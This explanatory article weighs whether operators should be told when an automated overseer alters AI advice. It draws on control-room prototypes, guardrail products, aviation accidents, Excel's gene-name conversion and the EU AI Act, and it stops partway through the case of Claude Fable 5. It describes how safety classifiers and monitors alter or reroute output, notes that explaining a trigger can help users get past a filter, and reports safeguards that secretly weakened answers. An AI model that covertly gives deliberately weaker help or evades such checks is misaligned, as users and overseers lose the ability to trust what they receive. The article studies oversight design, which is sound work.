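# Should operators be told when an automated overseer has altered AI advice?

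## How an automated overseer changes the advice an operator sees

In some workplaces, an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends actions to a person, and a second automated system checks each recommendation before the person reads it. The second system can rewrite, replace or withhold the recommendation. Designers therefore have to decide whether to tell the person when the advice on the screen differs from the AI system's original recommendation.

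The adviser is the AI system that produces the recommendations. The overseer is the automated system that checks them and can change, block or replace them. The operator is the person who receives the advice and acts on it, such as a control-room engineer, a clinician or an air traffic controller. An alteration is any change the overseer makes, and a notice is a message or mark that alerts the operator to it. Overseers also make mistakes, including false alterations, which are changes to sound advice, and missed errors, which are pieces of bad advice they let through unchanged.

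Designers can notify operators of every alteration, notify them of only some, or correct the advice silently and keep a record. They can also have the overseer flag doubtful advice without changing it. The choice depends largely on whether notices help operators catch errors, how much attention the notices take, whether operators come to rely on the overseer, and how their trust in the adviser changes. Few experiments test an automated overseer that alters AI advice, so most of the evidence comes from related settings such as air traffic control, process plants, cars and hospitals.

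### A control-room case

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for the people who run a national electricity grid. The assistant uses historical measurements and a computer model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses (the junctions of the grid) and 46 lines.

The operator types a question, such as how many voltage limits the grid breaches at a given hour. A language model picks an analysis tool from a list of nine and fills in the settings. The overseer, called a "governance layer", checks that the tool is on the list and that the settings are valid. Ordinary engineering software then runs the calculation and returns the results as numbered facts (F1, F2 and so on). The language model writes an answer that may cite these facts only by number, and the layer fills in the values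 with their units and times. If the model has typed a figure of its own or cited a fact that does not exist, the layer replaces the whole answer with a fixed-format summary of the latest results.

That last step is an alteration, and it was rare. Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 test tasks five times each. The layer substituted its own text in 4 (1.2%) of the 331 runs that ended in an answer. In a separate test on numerical tasks, it withheld 2 of 132 answers. One contained a figure that the results did not support, but the other contained a figure that the model had copied correctly, so withholding it was a false alteration. With the check switched off, one more run met the requirements of its task.

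How often the layer withheld answers depended heavily on the rest of the design. When the researchers removed the step that condenses results before the model reads them, the layer withheld 60 of 132 answers, although only 9 of the 60 contained an unsupported figure.

The layer also missed errors. In 11 of 310 runs on routine tasks, the model chose the wrong data source, date, hour or count. It once answered a question about forecast electricity demand using the generation forecast. The layer let these answers through because every number in them was genuine. It checks where a number came from but not whether it answers the question.

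An operator could trace all this, because each answer ends with a line naming the tool and settings behind it, the dashboard shows tool calls and validation status, and an audit trail stores every action. But Mylonas and colleagues describe no separate message when the layer replaces an answer. The delay would not reveal the replacement either, since the layer adds 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that takes about two seconds. No operators took part in these tests. A planned study will put operators in a simulated control room and measure, among other things, whether they catch answers drawn from the wrong source.

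Whether an operator can notice an overseer's intervention depends a good deal on when the overseer acts. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) sketches an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The assistant would propose a command with a justification and a preview, and the operator would have to confirm it. Software would also check the command against the state of the equipment, block it if it broke a safety constraint, and inform the operator. By then the operator would have read the advice and confirmed the command, so a silent block would look like a fault. The Greek layer acts before the operator has read anything, so the operator cannot tell that an answer was withheld.

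Some control rooms already use AI advisers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a grid control room, which recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours and leaves the decision to the operators. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an AI assistant from Honeywell advises operators on how to respond to alarms. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the company's own experts validated and approved that guidance, so people did the overseer's job in advance.

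### Four forms of alteration

Automated overseers are more common in general-purpose AI products, whose documentation shows four forms of alteration.

An **edit** changes part of the text. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that compares a model's answer with source documents and, in a preview feature, rewrites whatever the sources contradict. In one example, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, the source gives it as Jane, and the service corrects the name. The service returns the corrected text in a separate field, so the company that builds the application has both versions and chooses which one the user sees.

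A **replacement** swaps the whole answer for something else, as the Greek layer does. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter that can replace an answer with a preset message, a mode that AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls "block". The filter also has a "detect" mode that reports what it finds without changing anything, so a customer can measure how often it would wrongly alter answers before any user sees an altered one.

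A **removal** takes material out of the advice. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter that replaces names, addresses and other personal data with tags such as {NAME}. The technical trace returned to the application still contains the original values. An overseer can also remove the entire answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check may run before a response appears, and that the product may then withhold the content.

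The fourth form is a **switch to another model**. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how this works for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When automated classifiers flag certain requests, such as those for help writing software exploits, a less capable Claude model answers instead. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface get no automatic switch unless they set one up.

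This last case resembles the control room less closely, because the classifiers mainly check the request and the material the model reads, often before any advice is finished. The effect on the reader is still similar. Someone who asked one system for advice receives it from another, and the trigger may be a passage in an attached file rather than anything the person typed.

### Correcting advice and restricting it

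An automated overseer can alter advice to help the operator or to guard against misuse by the operator. Microsoft's service corrects a patient's name because the reader wants the right one, while Anthropic's classifiers send a request to a weaker model because the person asking might misuse a strong answer.

A corrective overseer serves the operator's own goal. If it doesn't report its changes, the usual reason is to save the operator's attention, and telling the operator more does no harm beyond the time it takes to read. A restrictive overseer may be working against the operator. Its owner has a reason for secrecy unrelated to attention, because a full explanation of what triggered the overseer could help the operator word the next request to get past it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) brought wider attention to a much-discussed case in which Anthropic's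 Claude Fable 5 model had safeguards that users could not see at first.

Masking personal data does not fit neatly into either group, since it protects the person named in the text. Some systems will both correct and restrict. A hospital might run one overseer that corrects drug doses and another that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, and a clinician who sees only that "the answer was changed" would not know which had acted. The corrective overseer is the main case in control rooms and clinics, and evidence about restrictive ones only partly applies to it.

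### What the operator can learn

"Telling the operator" can mean disclosing any of four things:

- that an overseer exists
- that it acted on this particular recommendation
- what it changed
- why it changed it

An employer can tell operators once, in training, that an overseer may alter the advice they see, which takes none of their attention during a shift. Telling them that a particular piece of advice was altered requires a signal each time. Showing them what changed can range from highlighting a word to displaying the adviser's full original text beside the new version. Telling them why it changed requires an explanation that the overseer is able to produce and the operator has time to read.

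Existing products differ in how much they tell users about an overseer's intervention. OpenAI shows that an additional check is running and warns that this notice does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule, but it reveals little about what the check found. The AWS filter replaces removed text with a tag such as {NAME}, which shows where the text was and what kind of information it contained. Anthropic shows that a switch took place and which model answered, and its help page lists the kinds of request that can cause a switch. Microsoft's service can explain why it judged a passage unsupported, but Microsoft recommends that mode for development and debugging, when engineers are the ones reading the explanations. For live use it recommends a faster mode without detailed explanations, so the people who rely on the answers do not see the reasons.

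Disclosing only the first item can leave people suspicious. In 2025 OpenAI began routing emotionally or legally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a more conservative model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users accused the company of secretly switching models. These users were consumers who had chosen a model and wanted to keep it, so their situation was very different from that of engineers on shift.

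### Alarms, status displays and records

Process industries such as oil refining and chemicals have spent decades working out which messages deserve an operator's attention. Their main standards define an alarm narrowly, as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in *When is an alarm not an alarm* by the safety consultancy exida. The consultancy blames much of the overload in control rooms on plants that send everything an operator might need to know through the alarm list, whether or not it calls for action.

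The definitions that exida quotes include two kinds of message milder than an alarm. An "alert" signals an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action, and a "notice" needs no timely response. The International Society of Automation covers such messages in a separate technical report, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023).

A status display shows a lasting condition and leaves it to the operator to look. Anthropic's label naming the model that answered works this way. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, asks for both a status display and alerts. The display should continuously show the AI system's current mode and confidence. Separate, conspicuous alerts should appear when a person must step in to keep things safe.

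A record goes into storage, and nobody has to read it at the time. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, treats notifying operators as the primary function of an alarm system, and the event log and long-term archive as additional functions. OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* reproduces the standard's wording, in which an alarm log is a short-term store and an alarm history is a long-term one.

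Most alterations by a corrective overseer would not qualify as alarms, because the operator has nothing urgent to do once the overseer has replaced a wrong figure with the right one. An alteration would qualify if the overseer removed a recommendation without replacing it while a power line was overloading, because the operator would then have to work out a response alone and quickly. A designer who decides against an alarm for each alteration can still use an unobtrusive mark beside the text, a status display or a log entry.

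### Trust calibration, automation bias and alarm fatigue

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. A well-calibrated operator accepts advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, or at least checks most carefully where errors are most likely. An overseer complicates this because the operator must now judge two systems but sees only the final advice. The operator may therefore credit the adviser with accuracy that came from the overseer.

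Automation bias is the habit of following automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. According to HFES, it can arise when people anchor on an AI system's recommendation before gathering information to agree or disagree with it. An operator who reads altered advice anchors on the overseer's version, whether or not they have been told about the overseer.

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alerts when there are many, or when many are false or irrelevant. Notices that need no action can add to it, as can notices about alterations the overseer made by mistake.

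### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They keep the quantities in view, and they are not an estimate for any real system.

An adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad and 950 are sound. Two overseers each correct 45 of the bad ones and miss 5. They differ only in how often they spoil sound recommendations: Overseer A spoils 19 (2%), and Overseer B spoils about 2 (0.2%).

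| | No overseer | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations repaired | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Bad recommendations missed | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Sound recommendations spoiled | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Total alterations | 0 | 64 | 47 |
| Share of alterations that are right | n/a | 70% | 96% |
| Errors that reach the operator | 50 | 24 | 7 |

Overseer A alters only 2% of sound recommendations, but about 30% of its alterations are wrong because sound recommendations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. In general, the share of alterations that are right is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of advice that is bad, *r* is the share of bad advice that the overseer repairs and *f* is the share of sound advice that it spoils. For overseer A, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019), or about 70%.

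The formula implies that if the adviser improves and the overseer does not, the overseer can introduce more errors than it removes. Suppose the adviser improves until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are bad, while overseer A stays the same. Overseer A now repairs 9 of the bad recommendations and spoils about 20 good ones, so fewer than a third of its alterations are right. About 21 errors reach the operator, compared with 10 if there were no overseer.

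For simplicity, the example assumes that every repair produces good advice and every false alteration produces bad advice. In practice, an overseer may replace one bad answer with another, or needlessly reword a sound answer without doing harm.

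## The case for telling operators every time

An operator who reads only the finished advice cannot see how often the overseer steps in. Supporters of a notice for every alteration consider this dangerous, and much of their evidence comes from aircraft whose automation handled a problem without alerting the crew. They also argue that anyone accountable for a decision should know what an overseer changed in the advice behind it.

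### Automation that hides a growing fault

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought that automated equipment did its job well in normal conditions but gave the people in charge too little feedback. When a fault grew beyond what the equipment could handle, those people had to take over suddenly, without knowing what had gone wrong or for how long. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he therefore disagreed with the many people who blamed accidents in high-risk industries in the 1980s on too much automation.

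He illustrated this with a thought experiment. A captain hands the controls to the first officer, and the airplane begins to pull to one side. The first officer holds it straight and soon remarks that it needs more and more correction, so the captain starts looking for the cause. If the captain had handed over to the autopilot, it would have made the same corrections without alerting the crew. They would have discovered the problem by chance, or when the autopilot could no longer compensate.

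In an incident a captain reported to NASA in 1987, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet while the autopilot held the wings level against the growing imbalance. To do this, the autopilot slowly turned the control wheel in front of both pilots, but neither noticed. The crew discovered the leak by chance, when the flight engineer noticed that a tank he was not using was emptying. By then the airplane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a simulator, and the flight engineer there also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report.

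Norman also used a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter airplane landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low and had received no answer. He did not realize that the captain was incapacitated, because this captain hardly ever answered. An operator who never receives messages from an overseer similarly cannot tell whether it is idle, busy or switched off.

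An overseer could hide the fact that an adviser is getting worse, much as the autopilot hid the fuel leak. Overseer A in the invented example repairs 90% of bad recommendations and spoils 2% of sound ones. If a software update raised the number of bad recommendations from 50 in 1,000 to 200, the errors reaching the operator would rise only from 24 to 36, which the operator could mistake for bad luck. Alterations would rise from 64 to 196, and an operator notified of each one would probably see that something had changed.

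A running count of alterations would show the same trend without a notice on each piece of advice, and it is closer to what Norman proposed. He cited the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform people. He wanted continual but unobtrusive feedback, like the talk of an experienced crew, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman also cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell 31,500 feet over the Pacific on February 19, 1985. In his account, an engine slowly lost power, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause. The NTSB's official report, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), gives a more complicated picture.

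The airplane was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. At about 10:11 the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and at 10:12:42 it stopped producing power. The loss of thrust on the right tended to make the airplane turn and roll that way. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could use only the roll controls on the wings, and could move them only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees.

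At first the autopilot kept the wings roughly level with 6 to 10 degrees of left wheel. As the airplane slowed, that was no longer enough. When the captain switched the autopilot off at about 10:14:50, the wheel was turned almost 23 degrees to the left, and the airplane had already rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It then dived into cloud, where the pilots lost their sense of which way was up. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon again. Two people were seriously injured.

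The captain knew from the start that the engine had failed, but not how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the airplane level. He was concentrating on the falling airspeed and did not look at the next instrument over, which showed the roll. The turned control wheel was also in plain view, but he was not holding it and did not regularly check it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". It still named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disengaging the autopilot after an engine failure, and he had more than three minutes to do so.

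The accident supports Norman's main point, since a crew can know about a fault without knowing how close the automation is to its limit. It is weaker evidence for notifying operators of every correction. The captain needed to know that the autopilot was nearing the limit of how far it could turn the wheel. An autopilot adjusts the controls almost constantly, so he would have learned very little from a message about each adjustment.

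An advocate of full disclosure can answer that an overseer's alterations are separate events and may be rare. They were rare in the Greek grid assistant, so notifying operators each time would be practical there. But this answer depends on alterations staying rare, and a single design change to the same assistant made them much more frequent.

### Losing track of what the automation is doing

David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied airline crews in simulators and combined the results with surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they describe an "automation surprise" as the automated flight system doing something the crew did not expect, or failing to do something they did expect. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

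They found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the airplane's odd behavior rather than from their displays, for instance when the airplane flew through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they might have little time to recover.

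A silent overseer meets the first and third conditions by design, and it also meets the second when the operator's training never covered the overseer. An operator without that training would also tend to discover a false alteration from its effects. For example, a grid operator who asked a question and got a standard summary instead of an answer might assume that the adviser had misunderstood and spend several minutes rewording the question. Woods (2025) has since extended the general argument to AI agents, warning in *When AI agents misbehave* that more capable software does more damage when it goes wrong.

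Yet Woods and Sarter did not recommend reporting everything the automation does. They judged that a sound played whenever the automation was moving the controls "may very well say too much". They wanted a signal when the automation was having trouble, taking extreme action or nearing the end of its authority, not for "simply any action". They also thought the signal should build up gradually, because an alarm with a fixed threshold often goes off too early or too late.

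Part of their reasoning was that people need more information and communication as a situation gets worse, so any extra work a display creates tends to come when the crew is least able to handle it. Another of the pilots' remarks was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." They also distinguished between displaying data and making its meaning easy to grasp. Cockpits already had small labels showing the autopilot's current mode, but crews still missed mode changes.

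So the research most useful to advocates of disclosure points toward selective messages. It also concerns systems that fly airplanes, and air traffic control trials are a closer comparison for altered advice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The pilots in the first crash had not been told that MCAS existed, a more basic problem than not being notified when it acted. Even so, people often cite MCAS as proof that automation should never act silently.

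KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that Boeing added MCAS because the new model's larger engines affected how the plane handled. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the wings meeting the air at a steep angle. It took that angle from a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 the sensor read too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

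The pilots could counter MCAS with switches that moved the stabilizer back, but using the switches also reset the system, which could act again five seconds later. Unless the pilots undid each movement completely, the effect accumulated. Late in the flight, the recorder registered 103 pounds of force on the control column, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

The crew did not know that MCAS existed. Neither the flight manual nor the training covered it, according to Indonesian investigators quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. In 2016 Boeing obtained approval from the US aviation regulator to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing also rejected the idea of a cockpit light for MCAS, the House Committee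 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports.

The pilots therefore did not know the system existed and had no signal that it was acting. A light labeled "MCAS" would have meant little to someone who had never heard of MCAS. A pilot who did know about it might have noticed it acting without a light, because a wheel in the cockpit turns whenever the stabilizer moves. Boeing relied on that wheel in its safety analysis, which assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unexpected stabilizer movement and respond within three seconds.

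The airplane's previous flight showed how optimistic this was. MCAS misfired then too, and the crew, who had no notice and knew nothing about MCAS, took a dangerously long 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. But they then used the cutout switches to stop the stabilizer from moving by itself and landed safely in Jakarta.

The MCAS case is strong evidence that operators should know an automated system exists, what it can do and how to stop it. It is less clear whether the case supports notifying them of each action. The Lion Air crew was already dealing with a shaking control column and false speed and altitude readings, and the KNKT concluded that the many alerts raised their workload and obscured the problem. An MCAS light might have helped them find the cause, or they might have overlooked it among the other warnings.

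A warning about the sensor might have helped more. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but Fierce Electronics reports that the alert did not work on 80% of the fleet. Similarly, an overseer could warn the operator when the data it relies on becomes doubtful, which would put the operator on guard before any particular alteration.

Lack of information was only part of the problem. The second crash came after Boeing had sent out a bulletin on how to handle the fault. The House committee's staff blamed a series of failures, including faulty engineering assumptions, management's lack of transparency and poor oversight by the regulator. MCAS also acted on the airplane itself, so the pilots had to fight it physically, whereas an operator who doubts altered advice can decline to follow it.

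### Responsibility for an altered decision

A doctor who signs a prescription answers for it, even if an overseer changed the dose before it reached the screen. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She uses the term for people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Bainbridge (1983) had already observed, in *Ironies of Automation*, that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems, and that the usual approach still leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

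Silent alterations also make it harder to judge whether an operator was careless. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow an automated cue without checking easily available contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. It links the failure to check with negligence. But an operator can hardly be called negligent for not checking evidence that the overseer has removed. If the adviser recommended 5 milligrams and an overseer wrongly changed this to 50 without saying so, the operator cannot see the original figure, which is the best clue that something is wrong.

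A notice can also leave the operator worse off. Suppose a message says only that the overseer altered the advice, and the operator has ten seconds to act. The operator cannot judge the change in that time, but an investigator can later point out that the message was on the screen. Something like this happened to the captain of Flight 006, whom the NTSB faulted for missing indications that were in plain view. It is fair to hold operators responsible only if they can see the original advice and have enough time to compare it with the new version. Anyone reconstructing the decision later needs a complete record, whether or not the operator saw a notice.

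### What the EU AI Act requires

European law puts part of this argument into legal form. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and many medical devices. Three articles bear on altered advice:

- Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
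- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organization using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, its limits and the arrangements for human oversight.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

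None of the three explicitly requires a notice for each alteration. An advocate could argue from Article 14 that nobody can interpret a recommendation correctly without knowing that a second system rewrote it. But a company that sells the adviser and the overseer as a single product can reply that the "output" is the final text and the overseer's edit is an internal processing step. On that reading, a log and clear instructions could be enough. The advocate's argument is stronger when a hospital buys an adviser from one company and adds an overseer from another, because the doctor is reading one system's output after a different system has changed it.

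Under the Act as adopted, the duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Whether the duties already bind a particular system depends on the final form of that amendment.

### Protective systems in process plants

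The process industries have a more specific rule in the international standard IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. These systems act automatically to prevent accidents, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Like an overseer, they can intervene without waiting for the operator.

The standard requires the operator's display to make available any status information critical to keeping the protection reliable. Its examples include indications that a protective action has taken place and that someone has bypassed a protective function. Plants must also alert operators to a bypass, through an alarm or an operating procedure.

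This is a useful precedent for disclosure because it comes from an industry that has worked hard to reduce unnecessary messages. But it does not apply to every alteration. When a protective system closes a valve, it puts the plant in a new state that the operator has to manage. A blocked recommendation is the alteration most like this, while a corrected figure usually leaves the operator nothing to manage.

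The rule on bypasses applies more directly. If someone switched off overseer B in the invented example, the errors reaching the operator would rise from 7 to 50 in every 1,000 recommendations, but the advice would look the same. An operator who is used to corrected advice needs to know when the overseer is off.

### Admitting to partial help

AI developers have written a related principle into their rules for models. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, if Claude decides to help with only part of a task, it should make clear that it is holding back and should not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. It may keep its reasons to itself. The constitution compares this to being a "transparent conscientious objector". OpenAI's Model Spec has a broader rule that a model should be open about its abilities and actions, especially where a reasonable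 user would find them surprising or important.

Advocates of disclosure can extend this principle to overseers. If a model misleads people by quietly giving them less than they asked for, they are no better off when a second system quietly cuts the answer instead. The adviser cannot disclose a change made after it finished writing, so whoever runs the overseer would have to disclose it. Anthropic did not follow this reasoning at first with Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards, but it later reversed that decision.

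The developers' principle concerns help that falls short, so it covers only some alterations. It applies to a removal or a switch to a weaker model. It does not obviously apply to Microsoft's correction of a patient's name, which improves the adviser's answer, and nobody expects a model to report every mistake it fixed while drafting. The Greek assistant's substitute summaries are a harder case, because every figure in them may be correct and yet they may not answer the operator's question. Under the principle, the operator should be told that the question may not have been answered, even if the overseer never explains why.

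## The case for correcting silently and keeping a record

In process plants, an event deserves an alarm only if someone can say what the operator should do about it. Supporters of silent correction apply the same test to an overseer's changes. If the overseer has already replaced a wrong figure with the right one, the operator has nothing left to do, and a message would only take up attention. The details go into a record for others to read later.

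### No response, no alarm

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to use only alarms that matter to the operator and have a set response. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector at the regulator, says a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. Pressing a button to acknowledge the message does not count as a response, according to exida's *To be an alarm or not to be*.

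One reason is that operators respond most dependably when they believe every alarm is valid and needs a response, according to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers. Each message that needs no response weakens that belief.

Several of the events that exida does not count as alarms closely resemble a corrective alteration. They are a message that an automatic step has finished, a database entry for later analysis, and information meant for an engineer or technician rather than the operator. Plants already make some corrections on this basis. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, engineers can set a limit that triggers an automatic control action or writes a log entry without raising an alarm. For example, a controller might open a valve slightly when a tank gets too full, while the operator carries on with other work.

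The argument works well for Microsoft's example, in which the overseer changes "Kevin" to "Jane" in a medical summary. It works less well for the Greek grid assistant's substitute summaries, because an operator whose question wasn't answered still has to ask again.

It also assumes that the correction is right. The operator should reject a wrong alteration, but nobody knows at the time which alterations are wrong. In the invented example, about 30% of overseer A's alterations are wrong, compared with about 4% of overseer B's. The claim that the operator has nothing to do is therefore reasonable for B's alterations but not for A's.

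And the test rules out only an alarm, not a small mark beside the altered text. Supporters of complete silence need further reasons.

### Speed, distraction and good corrections undone

An overseer can check a recommendation in milliseconds, while a person needs several seconds to read two versions and choose between them. If the operator had to approve each change, the overseer would lose most of its speed. Stability control in cars works without approval for this reason. It brakes individual wheels before the driver could react and shows at most a warning light. Speed is a reason not to wait for the operator's consent, but it is a weak reason to withhold a notice after the change, unless the operator would feel obliged to stop and compare the versions.

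A better argument against any notice is that it distracts the operator, especially if alterations come in clusters. An adviser is likely to make more mistakes when the grid or the patient is in an unusual state, so the overseer would alter more of its advice when the operator has the most to do. Woods and Sarter observed the same bad timing in cockpit displays. The usual example from process plants is the 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion, where merely informative messages helped to hide important ones.

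The third argument is that operators who know about a correction may undo it. If they see both versions, they may choose the original because it is more familiar or because the change surprises them.

Suppose a notice shows the operator both versions. Let *u* be the share of good corrections the operator reverses, and *v* the share of false alterations the operator reverses. With overseer A, 5 + 45*u* + 19(1 − *v*) errors remain in 1,000 recommendations, where the 5 are errors the overseer missed. If the overseer corrects silently, *u* and *v* are both zero and 24 errors remain, so notices reduce errors only if 19*v* is greater than 45*u*. The operator must be more than about 2.4 times as likely to reverse a false alteration as a good correction.

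With overseer B, which makes only 2 false alterations, telling the operator reduces errors only if the operator is more than 22 times as likely to reverse a false alteration as a good one. An operator who reverses half of the false alterations and a tenth of the good ones would cut errors from 24 to 19 with overseer A, but raise them from 7 to between 10 and 11 with overseer B.

So the case for silence gets stronger as the overseer gets better. This conclusion rests on arithmetic, not on evidence of how operators behave, and it leaves out other effects of silence, such as operators trusting the adviser too much because they never see its mistakes. Applying it also requires knowing how good the overseer is. An employer that thinks it has overseer B but actually has overseer A would choose silence for a system that spoils 19 sound recommendations in every 1,000.

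### Gene names turned into dates

Spreadsheet software has made that kind of mistake for decades. When someone enters SEPT2, the symbol for the human gene septin 2, Microsoft Excel treats it as a date and displays 2-Sep. MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. The conversion saves time for office workers typing dates but corrupts biologists' gene lists.

Researchers described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) later measured how common it was in Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in such files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names.

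That result attracted a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the errors to have declined. They checked 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020 and found converted names in 3,436 of them (30.9%). The share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020. The overall figure is higher than the earlier one partly because they covered a different set of journals and partly because they also detected names that had become five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates.

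These figures are shares of papers with at least one error, and one error in a long list may do little harm. Some scientists have argued that the errors hardly affect the papers' conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues disagree, and see the errors as a sign that many kinds of mistakes can go undetected in large spreadsheets.

Excel gave no notice of the conversion. The altered name was visible, but often among thousands of others. *The importance of being the HGNC*, an article about the committee that approves names for human genes, reports that many users did not know this was happening. In 166 of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, nothing else in the file identified the original gene.

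The committee eventually renamed 27 genes so that Excel would stop converting their names. MARCH1, for example, is now MARCHF1. Microsoft has added a setting that turns the conversion off and an optional warning. Microsoft's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* explains that the warning appears when a user opens certain text files and Excel is about to convert data, and that the user can then open the file without the conversion. Conversion remains the default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*.

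Medical laboratories face a related risk, which *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* describes as "harmful automation". Specimen numbers can be very long, and Excel by default keeps only the first 15 digits of a number and turns the rest into zeros. Two specimens whose numbers differ only after the 15th digit could end up with the same number.

Excel is only loosely comparable to an AI overseer because it applies a fixed rule to data that people enter and was never meant for genetics. The rule is wrong almost every time for a gene whose name looks like a date, whereas a hospital would test an overseer on medical advice before using it. Excel is more like an overseer that works well on the material its designers had in mind but is then used on something else, such as a new drug whose name resembles an old one. Biologists had neither a notice, which might have alerted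 them to the conversion, nor a copy of the original entries, which would have let them repair it.

### Claude Fable 5

A much larger public argument about silent alteration began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model had several new automated safeguards, most of them visible to users. If classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

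The safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips, worked differently. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but the safeguard made the answers less effective and gave the user no sign of it. Willison quotes the original description from the system card, Anthropic's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The methods included changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction ("steering vectors"), and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

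Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It had decided not to tell users when the safeguard acted on their requests.

Anthropic's reasons for restricting these requests were different from its reasons for hiding the restriction. The revised version of its *System Card* (2026) explains why it restricted them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build AI systems as risky as its own without comparable protections. It also did not want to help the companies most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

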